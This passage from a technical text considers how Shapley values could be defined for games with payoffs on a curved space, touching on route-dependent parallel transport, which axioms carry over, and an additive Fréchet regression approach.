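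We could avoid the choice by measuring each contribution as a vector that starts at the payoff of the coalition the player joins. But these vectors start at different points, so we have to carry them to a common point before we can average them, and on a sphere the result depends on the route. For example, if we carry a vector from the equator at longitude 0 straight to the north pole, it ends up at 90 degrees to the same vector carried first along the equator to 90 degrees east and then to the pole.

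The null player and symmetry axioms still make sense for payoffs on a curved space, because they involve only equality and the absence of change. Efficiency needs a way to combine the shares, and linearity makes sense only relative to a base point. There seems to be no published set of axioms for games with such payoffs.

One way to look for them comes from statistics. *Additive Fréchet Regression for Random Objects* (2026) defines additive effects of several variables on an output in a curved space. The definition uses only distances, needs no base point, and reduces to ordinary additive regression in a flat space. The Shapley value can also be obtained by fitting an additive game to $v$ with weighted least squares, and Chau and colleagues compute their shares this way. We could replace the squared differences in that fit with squared distances. We would still need to define an additive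 game on a curved space and find new axioms that single out the result from the alternatives.
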